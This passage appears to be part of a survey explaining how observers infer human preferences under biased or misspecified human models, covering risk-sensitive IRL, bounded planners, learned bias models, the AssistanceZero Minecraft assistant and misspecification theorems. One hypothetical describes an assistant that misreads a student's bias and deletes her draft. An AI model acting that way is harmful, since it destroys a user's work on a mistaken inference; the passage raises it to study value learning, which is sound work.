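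Fifty people then judged the walker who had doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% said that she preferred the café, close to the algorithm's 0.59. This match is limited support for the algorithm. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split, and the share of people who choose an answer isn't the same thing as one observer's confidence in it. The experiments do show that many people explain a choice by temptation or ignorance instead of only counting how often someone chose each option. But the walkers were invented, so the inferences couldn't be checked against real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

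### Caution, routine and limited planning

The choice formulas in the last section use average rewards, so they can't separate a dislike of a route from a dislike of its unreliability. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) replaces the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0.

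Suppose a tram always takes 30 minutes, while a bus takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 on the tenth. The bus averages 25 minutes. A commuter with α = 0.2 considers only the worst fifth of days. Half of those are 70-minute days, so the bus averages 45 minutes over them, and she takes the tram. She would take the tram at any α below 0.5. An observer who assumed she was risk-neutral would have to conclude that she dislikes something else about the bus as much as at least five extra minutes of travel.

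CVaR is a coherent risk measure, and using any such measure is provably equivalent to assuming the worst over a set of distorted probabilities. For CVaR with α = 0.2, the set includes every distribution in which each outcome is at most five times as likely as it really is, so the 70-minute day can count for half of all days. The same model can therefore cover people who don't know the odds. For example, people offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer it when the prize moves to black. Assuming the worst over a set of possible probabilities explains both choices, which no assignment of values to winning and losing can do with a single estimate of the odds.

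Singh and colleagues' algorithms use a person's behaviour to estimate both that set and the costs she is trying to avoid. They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data per person, the method predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, particularly when the risk was high. The study did not measure how cautious the drivers wanted to be.

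People also rely on routines. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe a person who chooses among routines, called "options", as well as single actions. An option, such as driving to work, has its own policy, a set of states where it can start, and a rule for when it ends. The person's choices among options follow the Boltzmann model.

In their example, a taxi driver has to take a passenger to a landmark beside her workplace. She knows the way to work, so she drives there first and then goes back one square. An observer who treats every turn as a separate decision sees a series of wrong turns and may conclude that she likes the streets on the detour. If the model includes the routine, the whole detour is one choice by someone who didn't look for a better way. The observer sees only the turns, so it has to add up the probabilities of all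 the sequences of options that could have produced them:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | reward)

Cundy and Filan's algorithm stayed accurate in the taxi world where standard Bayesian IRL failed. It was also much better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. It kept its advantage with only a weak prior about which routines a person had. However, the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of states, and Cundy and Filan say that scaling the method to realistic settings remains a significant challenge.

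Good planning takes effort, and people often stop early. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan, gives up, acts on the best partial plan found, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The length of each search is random. For instance, if the person has a 5% chance of feeling like stopping after each state she considers, and stops the second time this happens, she will consider 40 states on average and reach 100 only about 4% of the time.

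The search is imprecise as well as short. She considers state s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Here γ sets the amount of noise and is not a discount factor.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze with locked doors, keys and gems wants the blue gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys beforehand, and can no longer reach the gem. Earlier methods that assume goals always remain achievable can't explain this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that stops planning early could easily make that mistake. The robot that withheld a hint about a mathematical puzzle in the earlier example needed a human model like this one, which allows for a person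 failing to find a solution she wants.

The algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person has acted beyond the end of it, and it gives more weight to guesses that match the person's actions. It therefore doesn't have to solve fully for every possible goal in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that, across a range of planning problems, it inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian IRL baseline, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

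### When irrational people reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases in the same simulated worlds. They began with the Bellman update for a rational planner:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ V(s′))

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. They then changed one part of the update at a time, which gave eight kinds of irrational human.

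| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | an average that favours better actions, controlled by β |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | P raised to the power n and rescaled, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome look certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | P multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescaled, with ω negative for pessimists |
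| Reward | Prospect bias | gains and losses shrink to their logarithms, and losses count c times as much |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal | the most intense moment counts, however long the experience lasts |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | a smaller γ |
| Discounting | Myopic planning | she looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + k V(s′)) |

Chan and colleagues simulated humans in 20 random worlds of ten states. A robot watched each human for up to 30 steps and had to identify their reward function among 64 candidates, knowing the human's bias and its exact strength. With enough data, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting at which the robot did better than with a rational human, although the researchers had expected rational humans' rewards to be the easiest to infer. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made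 inference worse. Irrationality helps only if the robot understands the human's bias.

A rational human often behaves the same way under many different rewards. In one small grid world, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a smaller reward is close by. A rational human goes round the hole to the large reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so the robot can't infer the smaller reward's value. A human who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth 0, so the robot can infer its value.

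Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. If one action is always better than another by an unknown amount, a rational human's choices reveal nothing about the amount, but the exact choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational human with a known β determine it.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task, where a car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The drivers differed only in how much they cared about speed, which had four possible settings. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars in every case. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The robot typically gave the correct setting a probability of about 50% with a three-step planner, 44% with a five-step planner and 25% with a seven-step planner, which is no better than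 guessing. Chan and colleagues suggest that training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot might help, though they haven't tried it with real people. This would be another form of the teaching that CIRL encourages.

The researchers also tested a robot that assumed every human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. When the human had a systematic bias, this robot could end up with a worse estimate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the grid world, a short-sighted human takes the nearby reward because the other is too far off to consider. The Boltzmann robot infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. The error added by the wrong model was much larger than the differences in error between correctly modelled biases. Part of the added error may come from overconfidence, since the tests kept β at 10 and a robot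 with a lower β would have drawn weaker conclusions.

An approximate model of the human's bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann robot. A robot also did better when it modeled a human who looked a fixed number of steps ahead as having a smaller discount factor, or the reverse. But a robot needs a precise model to gain from the human's irrationality rather than only limit the damage.

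### People who are still learning

All of these models assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the robot watches. That assumption fails for a commuter in her first week, or a film lover who is still finding out which genres she enjoys. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is learning what she likes.

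They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than she does. But the observer may never learn how much she likes anything else. If she watches thrillers every night from the start, thrillers may be the only genre she can stand, or she may enjoy all genres equally. Whichever the observer guesses, the guess could be wrong by the same amount every night, however long the observer watches her.

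The observer can learn more if she is a Boltzmann learner, whose choices depend on estimated rewards that get closer to the true ones. The observer can then estimate the gaps between her true rewards from how often she chooses each option. Suppose that β = 1 and that, once she knows her tastes, she watches thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. The true gap between thrillers and documentaries is ln 7, or 1.95. If she first spends thirty evenings trying each genre equally often, her totals after a hundred evenings will be 59, 24 and 17, and the observer will estimate the gap at 1.24. After a thousand evenings the estimate will be 1.86, because the early trials make up a smaller share of her choices.

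Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the human's errors in estimating her own rewards shrink fast enough, the observer's average error also tends towards zero. The proof assumes that the observer knows β, and the error bound becomes loose if the human almost never picks some option. They point out that she eventually estimates her rewards perfectly, so the model doesn't describe someone with lasting limits on her ability to plan.

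### People who aren't paying attention

Limited attention can also make a large difference look small. As the last section explained, annotators in RLHF compare pairs of answers, and the standard model assumes that a nearly even split means the answers are nearly equal in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes that the log odds of a choice are

η + β × (difference in reward)

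where β measures how much attention the comparison gets and η is a default, such as a liking for confident or well-formatted answers. Both can differ from one comparison to the next. An even split may therefore mean that the answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw which few people notice. The number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows as 1/β², so at a tenth of the attention an annotator team needs about a hundred times as many labels.

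Uneven attention can reverse the inferred ranking of two answers even if most annotators judge each pair correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators can easily see that B is better than C, but they find A's merits hard to see against either B or C. A wins 60% of votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C. The standard model then ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

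In that example no single score per answer can fit the votes exactly. If each answer had one score, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, but here they add up to 2. Xing looked for the same pattern in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistent loops made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, a statistically significant difference. However, the loss from using a single score per model was tiny, and the result weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The data are evidence against a single score per model, but they don't show that attention is the reason, because the loops could also arise from pooling votes across many annotators and prompts, as Xing acknowledges.

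Xing also shows that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. If the defaults are unconstrained, they can be chosen so that any set of rewards reproduces the observed percentages.

### Is it a bias or a preference?

The observer in each of these models can find only the biases that its designer included. If Alice turned into D2 because a friend waved to her from the window, Evans and colleagues' observer cannot consider that explanation and may infer that she is impatient.

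Two formulas for the same bias can also predict different behavior. In Chan and colleagues' model of hyperbolic discounting, one step of waiting turns a value V into V/(1 + kV), which increases with V. If Alice followed this formula and received nothing on the way, she would prefer the same lunch beside D2 as at the start, so she would have gone straight to D1. An observer who used this formula could explain her actual walk only by adding noise.

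A model can fit behaviour well and still be wrong about which part of that behaviour is a mistake. The commuter with α = 0.2 and Chan and colleagues' pessimist, with ω set at about −0.044 per minute, both treat the bad day as if it came every other day. Both rate the unreliable bus at 45 minutes and take the tram every morning. Chan and colleagues count pessimism as an irrationality, a false view of the odds, so an assistant that adopted their model and knew the real odds would book the bus. Singh and colleagues treat caution as an attitude for the robot to learn and imitate, so their assistant would book the tram. The commuter's choices between these two routes can't show which assistant is right.

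Experiments with real people have the same problem, which is one reason Chan and colleagues used simulated ones. To check whether a robot has inferred someone's reward correctly, researchers need to know that reward. They have to infer it from what the person does or says, and that requires assumptions about which biases affect the evidence. If those assumptions are wrong, the researchers will be wrong about the person's preferences too, and the robot's agreement with them won't reveal the error.

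## Can the human model be learned from data?

A designer who writes biases into a human model by hand can only include ones that somebody has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this limit by training a neural network to learn from behaviour how a person acts on what she wants.

In one example, a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take. An observer that allows only for random error can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it treats her as a hyperbolic discounter, it might infer that she enjoys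 long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she can write it again.

### A planner with adjustable parts

Shah and colleagues define a planner as a rule that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both planners. Instead of a fixed rule, they used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers copy the steps of an ordinary planning algorithm. One layer combines each grid square's reward with the values of the squares around it, the next picks the best action, and the network repeats this ten times. Training can change these steps, so the network can learn to plan like someone who underestimates her chance of slipping.

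If the rewards are known, a computer can adjust the network until its policy matches the person's. Once the network is trained, the computer can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the policies match.

Adjusting the planner and the rewards together brings back the problem of the woman who always takes the fruit she likes least. A planner that seeks low rewards, paired with reversed rewards, reproduces a person's behaviour as well as a normal planner paired with the true rewards. A robot that planned well for the reversed rewards would go to the squares the person avoids. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't rule out such pairs, as a later section explains.

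Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he couldn't give this a precise meaning, because a planner with a separate rule for every environment is technically still one planner. In the code, it meant using a single network for all environments, with a small penalty that favours simpler networks. This doesn't exclude the planner that seeks low numbers, so they needed another assumption, and they tried two:

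- **Known rewards.** The researchers know what the person wants in some environments. The computer learns her planner from 7,000 of these, then holds it fixed and infers her rewards in 1,000 others.
- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The person is close to optimal. The computer first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent in 7,000 simulated environments. It uses this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards in 8,000 environments, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

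The near-optimal method's assumption about the human affects only where training starts. Filan pointed out that its influence therefore depends on incidental settings, such as the length of training, and suggested penalising the network for moving away from optimal planning. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said he had used the first approach that occurred to him, which seemed to work.

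Researchers can sometimes design experiments in which they know the rewards. Filan mentioned experiments that pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But this also relies on a human model, since a person who misjudges probabilities may not value the tickets that way.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and each move had some chance of slipping sideways. One person planned optimally, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

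To score a method, the researchers computed the best policy for the rewards it had inferred, then measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. The table averages their results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| Source of the human model | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
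| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no learning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both learning methods did better than assuming optimality or Boltzmann rationality with the same network, but neither beat assuming optimality when the person's choices had no noise. Most of the near-optimal method's advantage came from adapting to whether the person was noisy. With noisy people, it did only about one point better than the Boltzmann network.

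The best evidence that a network learned a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The known-reward method earned 98% or 99% of the maximum with them, compared with 75% to 77% for the Boltzmann network. The test was less informative about other biases. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. If a biased person still ends up on that square, a robot that assumes she is optimal will find it too.

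Using a network also reduced performance. When the simulated person was optimal and the robot correctly assumed so, the robot earned 87% with the network and 98% with the exact algorithm. The exact algorithm also did better with the person who planned only a few steps ahead, even though its model of her was wrong. It earned 88%, while the learning methods earned 81% and 83%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

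That conclusion fits the results for people whose choices had no noise. For people with noisy choices, the exact algorithm did far worse than either learning method. But Shah and colleagues used the same exact algorithm for all twelve people, so the experiment doesn't show how well an exact algorithm designed for noisy choices would do. Shah expected such an algorithm to beat the network.

He had also expected known rewards to help much more than they did. One explanation he and his colleagues give is that most of the simulated people were close to optimal, so the method that assumes near-optimal behavior started from a true assumption. For a person who is bad at a task, that assumption could be a poor starting point.

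The network learned poorly at first. Shah worked out by hand what it would need to plan optimally, found that the original design couldn't do it, and added a layer. Each method also needed 8,000 complete policies, far more than anyone could collect from one person. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

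A newer method makes the near-optimal assumption explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses no probabilistic human model. For each person, it takes an upper limit, ε, on how much value her behaviour loses compared with optimal behaviour, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If a commuter takes the train instead of a bus and ε is 2, the method keeps every reward function under which the train is better or the bus is better by at most 2. This limit is easier to check than a network's starting point, but someone still has to supply it. If ε is too small, the method may discard her true reward, and if ε is too large, the method excludes hardly any reward functions.

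### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each combination of planner and rewards predicted a person's actions after they moved the walls and left the rewards in place. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of true reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with neither assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 64% | 89% |
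| Learned, with some rewards known | 62% | 87% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 26% | 98% |

Choosing the method with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one with useless rewards. All the prediction scores are lower than they might otherwise be because several actions are often equally good, but the ranking is still striking. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that the model that predicts best may have the wrong reward, as happened here.

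The network trained with neither assumption could adjust its planner and rewards to each other, so the rewards it learned make sense only when combined with its own planner. Planning optimally for those rewards earned about as much as planning for random rewards, which is about zero because rewards and penalties roughly balance in these grids. Moving the walls didn't expose the problem, because the planner and the rewards still worked together in the new grids.

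### Building houses in Minecraft

Later researchers learned human models from recordings of real people and used them on a much larger problem. In *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft while an assistant helps. The person can see the plan of the house but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair earns 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses 1 for each incorrect placement or removal.

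An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then trained a network to predict both the plan and the person's next action, and had the assistant choose its actions by simulating their possible consequences.

As in any assistance game, the assistant needs a human model to infer the human's plan. Placing a stone block is evidence that someone is building a stone house only if people building other houses would be less likely to place one.

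The researchers compared eight human models. They trained two with reinforcement learning to build houses from a known plan, using no human data. One of these got a bonus for randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three others learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. Each of the last three combined one of the imitation models with a planning algorithm that favours humanlike actions that also earn more points.

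| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed in 10 minutes | Human actions needed with the resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 227 |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% | 204 |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 40% | 190 |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 201 |
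| Imitation plus planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% | 181 |
| Imitation plus planning, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 74% | 176 |
| Imitation plus planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 182 |

The prediction error is the cross entropy on sessions where people built alone. Assuming natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means a model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, while 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. People completed 80% of the house in ten minutes. The models based only on reward built faster than people did, and the imitation models built more slowly because their small errors accumulated.

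For the last column, the researchers trained an assistant with each human model, tested it with all eight as the simulated human, and took the median of the eight results. Without an assistant, the median was 241 actions. The choice of human model mattered a lot, since the worst assistant saved 14 actions and the best saved 65. The assistants all left the house about equally complete, with medians between 84% and 89%.

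The model that predicted people best produced an assistant that saved 40 actions, while assistants trained on the models that added planning saved 59 to 65. This advantage depends partly on the test. Simulated humans based only on reward needed far more actions than the rest, and the imitation models needed fewer, so the median mostly reflects how each assistant did with the models that added planning. When the simulated human was the imitation model trained on all sessions, which needed 200 actions alone, assistants trained on imitation models reduced this to between 163 and 166, those trained on models with planning to between 159 and 171, and those trained on purely reward-based models only to 191 and 192. The evidence against purely reward-based models is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding planning to imitation.

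The researchers chose the model that used all sessions and planning, and tested the assistant trained with it on 16 people. Each person practised on a house and then built it four more times, in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. Participants' average helpfulness ratings, out of 5, were 3.1 for the new assistant, 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Some were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall one block too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it helped to remove the others.

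This is good evidence that a human model learned from only 18 sessions can support a useful assistant for real people. But the study tested only one of the eight models with real users, so it doesn't show how much the choice of model matters for them.

*MindZero* (2026) also found a benefit from learning. Twelve people completed four household tasks in a simulated home with a helper whose language model inferred what they had in mind. A small model sped them up by 2.6% before training and 19.7% afterwards, with a standard error of 6.3 points. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23.4%, which is too close to the trained model's result to distinguish with so few participants.

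### Which actions were mistakes?

The five people who provided the Minecraft recordings built from plans the researchers gave them. The human models therefore learned from behaviour with a known reward, as in Shah and colleagues' known-reward method. The plans also determine which blocks were mistakes.

The assistant can learn from a correction if it has estimated from recordings how often people make a mistake and how often they fix it. Suppose that people place a wooden block in a given spot 90% of the time if the plan calls for wood there, and 2% of the time if it calls for stone. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees a person place wood should favour wood by 45 to 1. If she then removes the block, and people remove a wrong block 80% of the time and a correct one 2% of the time, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, almost back to even.

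Without the plans, a model trained on the same recordings could still learn that people sometimes place a wooden block and then remove it, and it could predict both actions well. But it couldn't determine whether the person had made a mistake, changed her mind or wanted to see how the wood looked.

The researchers also simulated 10,000 sessions with one of their imitation models, removed the plans, and trained a network to predict the next action. As an assistant, this network built only 2.3% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 240. The assistant from the assistance game built 26% and reduced them to 179. The gap isn't due only to the missing plans, because the two assistants also chose their actions differently.

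Outside experiments, records of what people did rarely include what they wanted. A model trained on records of thousands of students might accurately predict that the student in the opening example will miss her deadline. But the prediction would be the same whether she had underestimated the work or decided that a late paper was worth the extra time, so her assistant can't use the prediction alone to decide whether to warn her to start earlier.

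The AssistanceZero paper proposes a similar approach for language model assistants. Designers would write descriptions of many tasks, then have one language model play a person with a given task and another judge whether the assistant has completed it. The designers would again specify the reward in advance. This seems workable for programming, where tests can define success, but harder for questions such as how a person should spend her evenings.

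In general, somebody has to judge what counts as a mistake. A comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people need only label a few examples of biases. Horter and colleagues' experiment on biased annotators gives this some support, since their judge needed only 20 labelled examples of each bias. However, the researchers already knew the correct answer to every question.

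## How accurate must the human model be?

Every human model that designers write or train will be wrong somewhere, so they need to know how much a given error will distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They prove that this can happen, but also that under certain assumptions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward.

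### When is an inferred reward close enough?

Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes human model f while the person really follows model g. The observer sees the person's policy and infers a reward that would produce the same policy under f. Model f is robust to g if the inferred reward is always close enough to the person's real reward, whatever that reward is. To exclude odd cases, Skalse and Abate also require that the observer get close enough when f is correct, and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

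In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) began with a yes-or-no test of whether an inferred reward is close enough to the true one. The lenient version requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The strict version requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the observer assumes | Departures a lenient observer can tolerate | Departures a strict observer can tolerate |
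|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different entropy weight α |

The Boltzmann model does well on the lenient test. It still works for the commuter whose β varies from station to station, but it fails for the woman who always picks up the nearest fruit.

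The Boltzmann model also fails for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose someone can visit either a single shop worth 1 to her or a street of ten shops worth 0.9 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, the entropy bonus for having ten choices is ln 10, or about 2.3, so she goes to the street nine times in ten. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the shops on the street are better than the single shop.

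A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate replaced it with a distance called STARC. Ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. If a woman values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, multiplying all three values by 100 gives a distant list that describes the same tastes. Dividing the original values by 1,000 gives a list that is very close to its negative, which describes the opposite tastes.

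To compare two rewards, STARC removes any part of each that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to a length of 1, and takes half the distance between the results. For a single choice of drink, the first step subtracts the average, which turns values of 2, 1 and 0 for tea, coffee and water into 1, 0 and −1. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If another woman also likes tea best but prefers water to coffee, with values of 2, 0 and 1, her reward is at a distance of 0.5 from the first woman's. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but by their formula unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.) A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, up to a constant, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policy would go badly wrong.

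Skalse and Abate use this distance to state exactly which errors the Boltzmann and causal entropy models tolerate. The inferred reward stays within a distance ε of the true one only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for a slightly altered version of her reward. For ε = 0.1, the alteration can be up to about 20% of the size of the part of her reward that affects her choices. Changes that don't affect the ranking of policies are also allowed.

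### Small changes in behaviour

An observer never knows a person's policy exactly, because it has only a sample of her actions. Skalse and Abate therefore asked whether a small change in the observed policy could cause a large change in the inferred reward. They proved that it can for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models.

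The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. With β = 1, a woman who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for rewards of this kind, which may be rare. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because someone who values tea at 100 and coffee at 100.01 is also nearly indifferent.

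A similar problem arises when people are almost certain of their choice. If tea is worth 10, coffee 5 and water 0, a person with β = 1 chooses tea 99.3% of the time and coffee nearly all the rest. Someone with the values of coffee and water swapped also chooses tea 99.3% of the time. The STARC distance between them is 0.5, but an observer can tell them apart only by seeing the rare occasions when they don't choose tea. The difference would matter if tea were unavailable.

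### A wrong discount factor

Empirical estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, so a designer is likely to get the discount factor wrong. Suppose a woman leaving work can go straight home, which is worth 8 to her, or walk to a shop first. The walk is worth 0, and getting home from the shop with a good dinner is worth 10. Her discount factor is 0.7, so the shop route is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. With β = 1 she goes straight home on 73% of evenings, and an observer can infer that going straight home is worth 1 more to her than the shop route.

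Now suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows every value except the dinner's. It solves 0.9 × dinner = 7 and infers a value of 7.8 instead of 10. An assumed factor of 0.8 would give 8.75, and 0.71 would give 9.9, so the error shrinks as the assumed factor approaches the true one.

If the observer doesn't know what the walk is worth either, many pairs of values fit, such as 16 for the walk and −10 for the dinner, since 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7. With her real discount factor of 0.7, these values make the shop route worth 16 − 0.7 × 10 = 9, which is better than going straight home and so reverses her preference. If the observer had used the correct factor, several pairs would still fit, but they would all make the shop route worth 7.

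An assistant that also planned with 0.9 would still send her straight home, as she prefers. But her impatience may be a mistake, and 0.9 could then be the better measure of her interests. In that case her real reward would favour the shop route by 9 to 8, and the assistant would miss this because it had mistaken her impatience for a lack of interest in dinner.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, however small the error in the discount factor. Their theorem covers all three standard models, and for each there are people whose inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from their true reward.

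A wrong transition model causes the same problem. In a variant of one of their examples, a person walks on an icy grid. When she steps east, she lands due east, north-east or south-east with equal probability, and she slips the same way in every other direction. One reward gives her 1 for landing anywhere to the east and −1 for landing anywhere to the west. Another gives −1 for landing due east and 2 for landing on either eastern diagonal, with the opposite values for the west. A step east is worth 1 on average under both, so both produce the same behaviour on ice. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, she goes east under the first reward and west under the second.

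An observer that assumes the ground is dry must infer a single reward from her behaviour on ice. Since the two candidate rewards are a distance of 1 apart, the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The same applies if the ground is dry and she wrongly believes it is icy. An error about one action in one state is enough for the theorem to apply.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues study a learner that picks the reward under which the observed actions are most likely. They describe the reward by a few parameters, and measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of an action and the probability the model gives it. The divergence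 is zero for a perfect model.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. She follows the model except that, under her particular reward, she strongly favours a tiny interval around each action in the data.

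In Hong and colleagues' illustration, actions run from 0 to 1, and the observer takes an action near 1 as a sign that the person likes high numbers. She actually likes low ones, but she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval next to 1. The KL divergence stays below 0.01 only if she chooses from that interval no more than about once in 2,000 times, and the observer gets her preference wrong only if it sees one of those rare choices. They consider the construction unlikely to occur in practice.

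Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that its graph always curves downward by at least some amount c. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has come to prefer chocolate never switches back to vanilla. Averaged over possible data sets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

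so dividing the divergence by four halves the limit on the error itself.

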